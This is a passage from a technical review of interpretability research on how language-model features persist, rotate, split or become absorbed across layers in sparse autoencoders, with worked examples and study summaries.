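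Rotation describes the change in concept directions much better than the change in the stream as a whole. Between layers 8 and 11, where the models form most of their predictions, the best rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change in the stream, whose length also grew by a factor of 1.74. Oskin concludes that the model adds the answer as new content rather than converting earlier content into it. These results come from a single-author preprint on models with 125 million parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

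### Has the feature turned, or has the model added to it?

A concept's average direction can change a lot even if no feature changes direction. Suppose that, at the start of a region, the average difference between passages with and without cars is 3w₁, where w₁ is the direction of a feature for the word "car". Later layers detect that the passage is about a road trip and add 10w₂, with w₂ perpendicular to w₁. The new difference is 3w₁ + 10w₂. Its cosine with the old one is 3/√109 ≈ 0.29, almost exactly the average Henry reports, yet a readout along w₁ still gives 3. Henry scales every difference to length 1, so this case looks the same as one where the original feature has turned by 73 degrees.

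An intervention can help to distinguish them, since a feature that has turned should depend on its earlier version. In three models, Henry removed a concept's direction in the earlier regions and measured how far apart the two sets of passages were in the last region. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by an average of about 15 to 40 per cent depending on the model. So later directions depend partly on earlier ones, but most of the separation remained, perhaps because later layers detected the concept again from other information. In a companion analysis of 28 models, a later region depended on an earlier one in only 17.6 per cent of the pairs that Henry could test.

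The shared rotation between neighbouring layers is therefore the best evidence that features really turn. Oskin fitted the rotation without using the concepts, so errors in estimating concept directions can't easily explain why it predicts those directions so well. The MLP experiment offers a plausible mechanism, though its results are preliminary. Henry's large angles show that a probe direction from one layer can be a poor guide to the direction in a later layer, but they probably reflect both turning and the addition of new features. The drift of crosscoder decoder vectors could have the same two causes. The brief activity of multi-layer SAE latents is the weakest evidence, because dilution and the limit of 32 active latents could produce it even if every feature kept its direction.

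## When does one concept split into several features?

A researcher might find one latent for cars at layer 10 and separate latents for taxis, sports cars and hearses at layer 20. The model may have split the concept somewhere between these layers, or the two dictionaries may divide the same information differently. "Splitting" can mean three things, only two of which happen inside the model.

### Three kinds of splitting

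Feature splitting originally meant a change in the dictionary while the model stayed the same. Bricken and colleagues found that a broad latent can break up into narrower ones when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites their example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

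A model can also spread one feature over many units of the next layer without splitting it, as InceptionV1 seems to do with its car feature across dog neurons. Finally, a model can specialise, so that deeper layers rely more on narrower features such as "taxi" or "sports car" than on the general car feature.

| | Where it happens | What a passage about a taxi activates |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary splitting | In the SAE, at a single layer | A taxi latent where a smaller dictionary had a car latent |
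| Spreading | Between layers of the model | Many units, each to a small degree |
| Specialisation | Between layers of the model | A taxi feature, with or without the general car feature |

Dictionary splitting and specialisation are easy to confuse, because both put a taxi latent where one expected a car latent. Training a larger dictionary at layer 10 can help tell them apart. If taxis have their own latent there too, layer 10 already distinguished them from other cars, and the smaller dictionary had no separate latent for them.

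### How a general latent falls silent

When a latent splits completely, the narrower latents together still cover the concept. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains in the dictionary and seems to track the concept, but no longer activates in some cases where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

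Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, where w₁ is the direction for "car" and w₂ is the direction for "sports", the property that makes a car a sports car. "Sports" is active only when "car" is. If each feature has strength 1 when active, the activation is w₁ for a hatchback and w₁ + w₂ for a sports car.

An SAE could use one latent for each feature. Both latents then have activation 1 on a sports car, so an L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, comes to 2. Or the SAE could replace the sports latent with a merged one whose decoder vector is (w₁ + w₂)/√2, which also has length 1. With an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, this latent reproduces the sports car on its own:

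√2 × (w₁ + w₂)/√2 = w₁ + w₂

The car latent must now stay silent on sports cars. Changing its encoder vector from w₁ to w₁ − w₂ is enough:

hatchback: (w₁ − w₂)·w₁ = 1

sports car: (w₁ − w₂)·(w₁ + w₂) = 1 − 1 = 0

The merged latent can use the encoder vector √2w₂, which gives 0 on a hatchback and 1.41 on a sports car.

| | Car latent | Second latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback, either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
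| Sports car, separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sports car, merged latent | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row, so training favours the merged latent. If the penalty is instead the number of active latents, it falls from 2 to 1 for a sports car. The proof by Chanin and colleagues also gives 1, because it does not fix the length of the decoder vectors.

Absorption can be partial. Let δ be the share of the car feature that the merged latent takes over on sports cars. With decoder vectors of length 1, a formula in Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, gives the penalty

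(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty falls from 2 without absorption to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Each increase in absorption lowers it, so training can reach full absorption gradually.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present.

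Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation was 0.67 if both features were present and 1.00 if the general feature was alone. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent activated weakly as a correction. With the specific feature at strength 1, the latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1 and zero when it had strength 0.75.

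### Why absorption can look like a concept fading

Suppose layers 10 and 20 produce exactly the same activations for every passage about a car. The SAE at layer 10 has separate latents for "car" and "sports", but the SAE at layer 20 has one merged latent for sports cars and a car latent that is active only for other cars. If one car passage in four is about a sports car, the car latent is active on all car passages at layer 10 but on only 75 per cent of them at layer 20. On a passage about a Ferrari, its activation is 1 at layer 10 and 0 at layer 20.

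The dot product of the stream with w₁ is 1 at both layers for every car, so only the dictionary has changed. The second latent's decoder vector has turned by 45 degrees, from w₂ towards w₁, which could make it seem that the model had replaced the general feature with a narrower one, and that "sports" now included part of "car". With partial absorption, a feature would instead appear to grow weaker on some inputs.

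Adding up what all the active latents contribute along w₁ is a better check than comparing decoder vectors, which would miss the problem because the car latent's decoder vector is w₁ in both dictionaries. On a sports car, the merged latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1, which is all of the missing car feature. This check requires a direction for the concept from outside the dictionary, such as a probe's.

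The same activation could also come from a single sports-car feature whose direction includes part of the car direction. In that case, the merged latent would describe the model accurately. Training a dictionary on these activations cannot show which case is true.

### Measuring splitting and absorption with first letters

To measure absorption, researchers need a concept whose right answer they know for every input, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, then asked for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

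No SAE had a set of first-letter latents that classified words as well as the probes did. Latents in the sparser SAEs were usually right when they activated but missed many words. Those in the less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but had more false positives.

Chanin and colleagues detected splitting with probes limited to k latents. They counted a concept as split if allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE at layer 0, for example, one latent responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". Using both raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find.

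Their main example of absorption is the word "short". A latent at layer 3 responds to most words that start with "s" and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

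Removing this latent changed the model's answer far more than removing any other, but removing only the part of its contribution outside the "s" direction had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the residual stream still represents the first letter of "short" and that the model uses it, even though the "starts with s" latent does not activate.

The absorption rate counts cases like this one. For each letter, the researchers take the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every one of the main latents is silent. They then estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 (in the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the others). The rate is

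absorption rate = cases of absorption / words that the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe classifies 400 words correctly. If the main latents miss 60 of those words, and 40 of the 60 meet the two conditions, the rate is 40 out of 400, or 10 per cent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measured rate of absorption is probably too low, since it doesn't count partial absorption or cases in which several latents absorb a feature together.

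The absorption rate showed no obvious pattern from layer to layer, but the affected letters differed widely between SAEs. This variation matters more than the average when following a concept through the layers, because a general latent could fail on "short" at one layer and on other words at the next without any underlying trend in the model. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model gives its answer, so interventions at the word itself have little effect. Chanin and colleagues still expect absorption to continue in later layers.

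First letters are convenient to test, but they are an unusual kind of concept. A word's spelling fixes its first letter, so the word "short" always starts with "s". A Ferrari is likewise always a car, but passages about cars vary far more than single words do, and these results do not show how often a general car latent would fail.

### Is there a correct dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues test whether splitting ends once a dictionary is large enough for each latent to match one feature of the model. They conclude that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

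To test whether SAEs are complete, they trained eight on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represents.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so as a rule of thumb, a latent counts as novel if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE (about 43 per cent) were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was also considerably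 higher on text where this latent was active.

A concept can be missing from a small dictionary altogether. If the dictionary at layer 20 has no "taxi" latent, that alone doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because the sparsity penalty rewards combining features into a single latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. Unlike absorption, which requires one feature to imply the other, this merging can happen even when the colour and shape are independent.

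To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 units and represents each decoder vector as a combination of about four of them. For example, it broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the matching latent out of five in 73 per cent of 1,000 cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

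This shows that many latents have recognisable parts, but it is weaker evidence that those latents are not real units of the model. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. A model could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because later layers process Einstein much like other scientists, and its decoder vector would break down in the same way. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

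Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread leaves open whether "true features" exist or features are just a useful abstraction. Benchmark scores do not settle the question. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

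A geometric argument also suggests that larger dictionaries are not enough. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. It shows that in a standard SAE with a ReLU, a group of latents cannot pick out exactly that set by all being active at once if other inputs lie between the concept's members. For example, if activations for buses lay between those for taxis and those for sports cars, no such group could include both kinds of car and leave out the buses, however large the dictionary. The result does not rule out covering "car" with several latents of which any one is enough, which is how a split concept usually looks.

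### Training dictionaries that keep general latents

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by making general latents useful on their own. They consist of several nested dictionaries trained at the same time. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and each larger one includes all the latents in the previous one and adds more. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can without the latents outside it.

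In the car example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the car latent but nothing for "sports". With the car latent at 1, the reconstruction of a sports car misses only w₂, a squared error of 1. If the latent is off, the squared error is 2, and this increase can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard and Matryoshka SAEs in a toy model with known features. In the standard SAE, but not the Matryoshka SAE, the general latent turned off whenever a specific feature was active.

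Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) write in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka SAEs also substantially reduce absorption and splitting in Gemma 2 2B. They describe the reconstruction as competitive, whereas Jin and colleagues list poorer reconstruction among the method's drawbacks. Some latents remain redundant or composite, and a new training run may produce different latents.

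To find latents that stay useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka SAE, selected the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions, and started again with those latents' encoder vectors fixed. After seven rounds at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 of roughly 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. These latents were consistently useful, but training did not rediscover them independently, because each round reused the encoder vectors selected in the previous one.

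Jin and colleagues change the penalty instead. An ordinary sparsity penalty is computed separately for each input, but theirs is computed over a whole batch. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. They then add these values for each pair of latents with similar decoder vectors, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two vectors.

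Consider a batch of three hatchbacks and one sports car:

| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the car latent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Activations of the second latent | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| L1 penalty for the batch | 5 | 4.41 |
| Sum of the two batch values | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.15 |
| Squared cosine similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| New penalty for the pair | 0 | 1.57 |

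The L1 penalty is lower when the latents are merged, whereas the new penalty is lower when they are separate. Even without the weighting by similarity, the sum of the batch values rises with absorption, provided absorption is strong enough relative to the specific feature's share of the batch's activity. This condition held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs affected by absorption in the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained. They report that the new penalty reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. One risk is that the penalty would discourage an SAE from learning accurate decoder vectors for distinct features of the model that have similar directions, such as "taxi" and "hearse".

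*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning specific latents to general ones and allowing a specific latent to activate only if its general latent is also active. If "sports" is assigned to "car", the car latent cannot turn off on a sports car while the sports latent stays active. The car latent could still become very weak, because any activation above zero is enough.

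Cao and colleagues also show that latents which activate together need not be related. In their SAE, a general latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active whenever a latent for political words, such as "Republican", was active. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20 per cent of all tokens, so it appeared to be the general version of many unrelated latents.

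They therefore add a second test, in which they train a probe to detect when the specific latent is active and compare the probe's direction with both latents' decoder vectors. The pair's score is the lower of the two similarities, so it is high only if the general latent also points towards the specific concept. The political latent fails this test. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs learn many more meaningful pairs than earlier SAEs, and match or exceed them on absorption and splitting. Between layers, too, a narrow latent at layer 20 that activates only when "car" was active at layer 10 may have nothing to do with cars.

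### When are two latents the same feature?

Following a concept through several dictionaries requires a rule for deciding which latents correspond. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder vectors. Activation similarity measures whether the latents are active on the same inputs:

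activation similarity = average of zⱼzₖ / √(average of zⱼ² × average of zₖ²)

where zⱼ and zₖ are the activations of the two latents. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

They prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose one latent is active on taxis and another on all other cars, and both have the decoder vector w₁. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two latents that have perpendicular decoder vectors but are always active together in the same proportion have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. If the rest of the model responded linearly, causal similarity could not exceed activation similarity, but two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors could still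 have the same effect on the output.

Matching each latent only with its closest counterpart also hides splitting. Suppose a car latent divides into one latent for sports cars, with a quarter of the original's total squared activation, and one for all other cars, with the rest. Their activation similarities to the original latent are √0.25 = 0.5 and √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so keeping only the better match would miss the sports-car latent.

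Suvorikova and colleagues therefore divide each latent's squared activation among several counterparts, choosing the division that best matches the two dictionaries as a whole. In simple models of splitting and absorption, this recovers the right shares. For example, it would assign a quarter of the car latent to sports cars and three quarters to other cars. The result is less clear-cut in a full dictionary, because thousands of other latents can also be matched to the same counterparts.

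Their method compares dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. Decoder similarity is unreliable between layers because features can change direction. Activation similarity can still be calculated by using the same text at both layers, but absorption can lower it. In the example where one car passage in four is about a sports car, suppose the car latent is intact at layer 10 but doesn't fire on sports car passages at layer 20. The two latents have an activation similarity of 0.87, even though the model represents "car" identically at both layers.

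## How many of a layer's features come from the layer before?

Estimates of the share of latents that continue from one layer to the next range from about a fifth in the later layers of GPT-2 small to more than 95 per cent in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. These figures come from separate sparse autoencoders for each layer, and they depend strongly on the rule researchers use to match latents.

### Three ways to match latents

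One way is to run text through the model and compare when latents are active. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small with 10 million tokens. Each layer has 24,576 latents, which gives more than 6 billion pairs in neighbouring layers. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two activations and three measures of overlap. Suppose a car latent is active on 400 tokens, and a taxi latent in the next layer is active on 100 of the same tokens:

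- **Necessity** is the share of the taxi latent's tokens on which the car latent is also active, 100/100 = 1.
- **Sufficiency** is the share of the car latent's tokens on which the taxi latent is also active, 100/400 = 0.25.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is, 100/400 = 0.25.

Another method, which needs no text, links each latent in the later layer to the latent in the earlier layer with the most similar decoder vector. Several later latents can therefore share a predecessor.

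Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead look for the one-to-one pairing that makes the weights of the two dictionaries as similar as possible overall. This forces every latent to have a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. In the invented example below, the earlier layer has latents for cars, dates and French text:

| Latent in the later layer | Closest decoder vector in the earlier layer | One-to-one partner |
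|---|---|---|
| Sports car | Car | Car |
| Taxi | Car | Date |
| French text | French text | French text |

Balagansky and colleagues also adjust for scale. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries they used, a latent is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold θ. They multiply each latent's decoder vector by its θ and divide its encoder vector by θ, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The new decoder vector is the smallest contribution the latent can make when active. Thresholds tend to rise as the residual stream grows, so comparing the rescaled vectors takes the actual size of the contributions into account.

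They then asked a language model to compare written descriptions of the matched latents in Gemma 2 2B. Hardly any pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, but more did after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained considerable for about five layers.

The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to differences between the dictionaries. The average number of active latents is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents predicted the next layer's residual stream better.

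They also skipped a layer by encoding the residual stream before it, swapping each latent for its partner, and decoding with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this had little effect on the model's predictions. But decoding with the same dictionary used for encoding, without matching, worked at least as well. The result is therefore better evidence that neighbouring streams are similar than that the pairs are correct.

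### Passed on, combined or specialised in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a latent in the next layer. They chose this threshold by judging whether machine-written descriptions of random pairs of latents meant the same thing. By this rule, more than half of the latents disappear at each layer, and more than half of those in the next layer are new. The figure rises to 80 per cent in the later layers. One latent that persists responds to "panic" and has a close counterpart in every layer from 0 to 5.

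A latent might have no counterpart in the next layer because that layer's dictionary fails to represent a feature the model still has. To check this, the researchers took the part of the next layer's stream that its dictionary did not reconstruct and measured how much of it lay along the missing latent's decoder vector. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggest that they may have split or merged with others. But the test would also miss a feature that has changed direction, or one that other latents reconstruct, as happens in feature absorption.

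Some new latents resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia resembles an AND gate because it was almost never active unless two layer-1 latents were both active, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for names connected with Estonia (each had a necessity of at least 0.999). A layer-1 latent for the word "Life" was almost always active when either of two earlier latents was, like an OR gate.

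High scores on these tests do not prove that a latent acts as an AND or OR gate. An AND gate must also be active whenever both inputs are, but if the two Baltic latents were active together on 1,000 tokens and the Estonia latent on only 100 of them, both necessities would still be 1. An OR gate must also be inactive when neither input is active, which high sufficiency does not guarantee. Balcells and colleagues describe the combinations as approximate and give examples rather than a count.

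The researchers also give examples of specialisation, which they found by grouping latents that are often active together. A layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. A layer-5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, and a related one at layer 7 responds mainly to "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officers. The researchers have no theory of how this happens, and dictionary splitting could produce the same pattern.

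Researchers tested whether the relationships between latents in adjacent layers are causal by removing individual latents and measuring the effect on latents in the next layer. The effect was larger on average for pairs with more similar activations, but the association was weak. Removing one latent at a time can also miss a real cause if a second latent produces the same effect.

### Where a latent comes from in Gemma 2 2B

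Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, looked for the origin of latents within each layer of Gemma 2 2B. For a latent in the stream after a layer, they find the closest decoder vector in three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the attention block's output and one for the MLP's output. The cosine similarities suggest four cases, with separate cut-offs for "high" and "low" at each layer:

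| Case | Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to an attention or MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the earlier stream | High | Low |
| Processed by the layer | High | High |
| Newborn in the layer | Low | High |
| Unexplained | Low | Low |

A layer-17 latent for particle physics had a similarity of 0.48 to a latent in the earlier residual stream and 0.79 to an MLP latent for theoretical physics. The researchers interpret the layer-17 latent as an existing feature to which the MLP added information.

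They then checked which predecessors were active on the same tokens as the target, using 5,000 tokens from web pages, short stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They classified the target as coming from the earlier stream if only its closest latent there was active, from the MLP if only the MLP predecessor was active, and "from nowhere" if no predecessor was active. Because this classification requires no minimum similarity, it can include much looser matches than the 0.95 rule for GPT-2 small.

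"From nowhere" was the largest group overall, which Laptev and colleagues think may reflect sporadic activations or matching errors. The groups changed with depth in three stages:

- **Layers 0 to 5:** Many latents have no clear origin, and the pattern begins to stabilise around layer 5.
- **Layers 6 to 15:** The shares of the groups are fairly stable.
- **Layers 16 to 25:** More latents come only from the earlier stream. Those that come only from the MLP become less common after a small peak at layer 18, which suggests that the model forms fewer new features.

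This seems to contradict the finding that most latents in the later layers of GPT-2 small are new, but the two could both be right because the studies used different models, dictionaries and matching rules. A latent's origin can also vary between tokens, so these figures are shares of activations rather than fixed shares of the dictionary.

Laptev and colleagues found a similar three-stage pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with boundaries around layers 8 and 16. Attention was a much more common source of features in Llama than in Gemma, but they suspect their attention dictionaries for Gemma were not good enough. The Gemma results may therefore understate how often attention writes new features.

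### Does removing a predecessor switch off the later latent?

To test the matches, Laptev and colleagues removed predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the target latents switched off. They used five tokens from each of 35 web texts, which gave 13,106 target activations. They removed each predecessor by subtracting its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, from the residual stream or from the output of the attention block or MLP. They excluded latents "from nowhere", which were the largest group.

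Removing the closest predecessor switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This is good evidence that the decoder similarities identify real dependencies. Predecessors in the residual stream had the greatest influence. Removing a predecessor also reduced the target's activation more when no other predecessor was active.

When a target had several predecessors, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. In many cases, the target stayed active with no active predecessor about as often as it switched off, so some of its causes must have been missing from the matches. These could include latents at other token positions, whose information reaches the target through attention.

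Whether a latent switches off also depends on its threshold. If the threshold is 2, a latent with an activation of 2.1 switches off when it loses only 0.2, but one with an activation of 10 stays on even if it loses 7. For this reason, the researchers also measured

activation change = 1 − (new activation / old activation)

which is 1 for the first latent and 0.7 for the second.

Successful deactivation shows that the later latent depends on the earlier one, but not that the rest of the model uses either, since passive persistence would produce the same result.

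Researchers can follow a latent across several layers by linking the closest matches between neighboring layers, which may reveal traces of earlier concepts. Laptev and colleagues cite a finding that strongly amplifying a layer-12 latent for London makes the model write about fashion and design. When they traced this latent backwards, its predecessors in earlier layers were related to fashion. They suggest that the London latent still contains some of this meaning. It may have inherited that meaning, but each link is only the closest available match, so the chain could also have shifted from one concept to another. Balagansky and colleagues found that combining matches across successive layers became less reliable as the distance between layers grew.

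The chains can also help control what a model writes. Laptev and colleagues wanted to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts in response to a prompt about theoretical physics. Suppressing linked latents in several layers worked better than suppressing only the latents they had first selected.

### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

It is also possible to estimate how much carries over without matching latents. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit a linear map from one layer's stream to a later one and subtract its prediction:

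r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

Here A is a matrix, c is a constant vector and r is the remainder. They train the later layer's dictionary on r instead of the full stream, and add the prediction back to reconstruct the stream. The map can account for the car feature if it keeps its direction, becomes longer or rotates in the same way on every input. A feature that appears only when two others occur together is harder to predict, so at least part of it should remain in r.

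The map explained a large fraction of the variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the fraction fell as the distance between the layers increased. This fraction can differ from the share of features that come from the earlier layer. For example, a layer might have one feature with variance 900 and 99 independent features with variance 1 each. A map that predicts only the large one explains 900/999, or about 90 per cent, of the variance, even though the other 99 features could be new. An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the later layer inherited the information.

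Poduval and colleagues compared these residualised dictionaries, or ReSAEs, with ordinary SAEs. In the table, redundancy is the average cosine similarity between a decoder vector and its closest neighbour, measured with 80 active latents per layer. The last row gives the increase in prediction error when they replaced the stream at several layers in a single run.

| | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
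| Variance reconstructed, Pythia-1.4B | 82.3–90.2% | 78.0–86.4% |
| Redundancy, Pythia-1.4B | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Increase in prediction error, Gemma 2 9B | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |

In Gemma, the ReSAEs roughly halved the damage from replacing several layers, even though earlier replacements had already changed the inputs to later dictionaries. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in this test when very few latents could be active, but ReSAEs did better when 160 or 320 could. The ReSAE reconstructions also combined more predictably. With ordinary SAEs, particularly very sparse ones, the damage from replacing all four layers together was far from the sum of the damage from replacing each separately. ReSAEs came much closer to that sum when they had at least 80 active latents per layer.

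These results suggest that separate dictionaries learn much of the same information repeatedly. However, the comparison does not give both methods the same number of latents. With 80 active latents per layer, an ordinary SAE reconstructs the fourth selected layer from 80 latents, whereas a ReSAE can also use up to 240 from the three earlier selected layers through the linear maps. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better than ReSAEs for removing a misleading attribute without losing other useful information.

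### Why the estimates differ

The matching threshold can matter more than the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 small dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues, but counted a latent as persisting if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with one in the next layer. They did the same for Gemma 2 2B:

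| Transition | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 13.2% | 17.2% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 84.0% | 48.1% |
| Later layers | 60–70% | More than 95% |

In GPT-2 small's later layers, 60 to 70 per cent of latents persist by the 0.3 cosine rule, compared with about 20 per cent by the correlation rule. A cosine of 0.3 is a loose match. Cho and colleagues note that it is three times the average similarity of random pairs, but each latent has 24,576 possible partners. If similarities vary around 0.1 as much as those of random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a latent's best match by chance would typically have a cosine of about 0.24. The 0.3 rule may therefore count some pairs that are barely better than chance.

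The number of layers between two dictionaries matters too. If 80 per cent of latents survive each layer and every latent is equally likely to be lost, only 33 per cent remain after five layers. But if the same 80 per cent always survive and the model replaces the rest at every layer, 80 per cent remain. Both cases give the same figure for neighbouring layers, so that figure is weak evidence of whether a car latent from layer 10 still exists at layer 20.

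Even two dictionaries for the same layer may not match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. To count as a match, two latents needed a similarity of at least 0.7 between both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors. Only 42 per cent of latents matched for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for one in Llama 3 8B. Changing the sparsity can have a similar effect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 50 to 76 per cent of decoder vectors had a match at a threshold of 0.7 when only the number of active latents changed.

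Shared starting weights could instead make two layers look more alike. According to Paulo and Belrose, every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed, so the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found probably depend on this choice. The same concern applies to Laptev and colleagues' Gemma results. But Balagansky and colleagues found that latents with the same number in neighbouring layers were poor matches, so the dictionaries had not simply kept their original order. The concern is smaller for the GPT-2 small dictionaries, which use an older design that is more consistent across seeds.

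Unmatched latents may also carry relatively little information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents that change with the seed individually have little effect on reconstruction or prediction. They tend to lie in subspaces that reappear across seeds, so different dictionaries may divide the same information differently. In six comparisons by Suvorikova and colleagues, latents with about 10 per cent of the total squared activation accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the measured difference between dictionaries. Counting every latent equally can therefore overstate how much the information in two dictionaries differs.

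A useful baseline would be the agreement between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. Suppose 42 per cent of latents match in this comparison, and 40 per cent match between layers 10 and 11. Nearly all of the 60 per cent mismatch between the layers would then appear even without changing layers, so it would not show that 60 per cent of the features at layer 11 are new.

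## What can a probe show about a concept in later layers?

Matching latents across layers depends on how each dictionary divides up the activations. A linear probe avoids that problem, because the researcher chooses the concept and labels the examples. A probe for "car" consists of a vector w and an offset b, and it classifies a passage as being about a car if

w·h + b > 0

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and token.

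### A test for "car"

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 passages, half of them about cars, and records the residual stream at the last token of each passage after every layer. The test has three steps:

1. Train a probe at layer 8 on 1,500 passages and measure its accuracy on the other 500.
2. Apply the same w and b, unchanged, at every later layer.
3. Train a new probe at each later layer, using the same 1,500 passages for training and the same 500 for testing.

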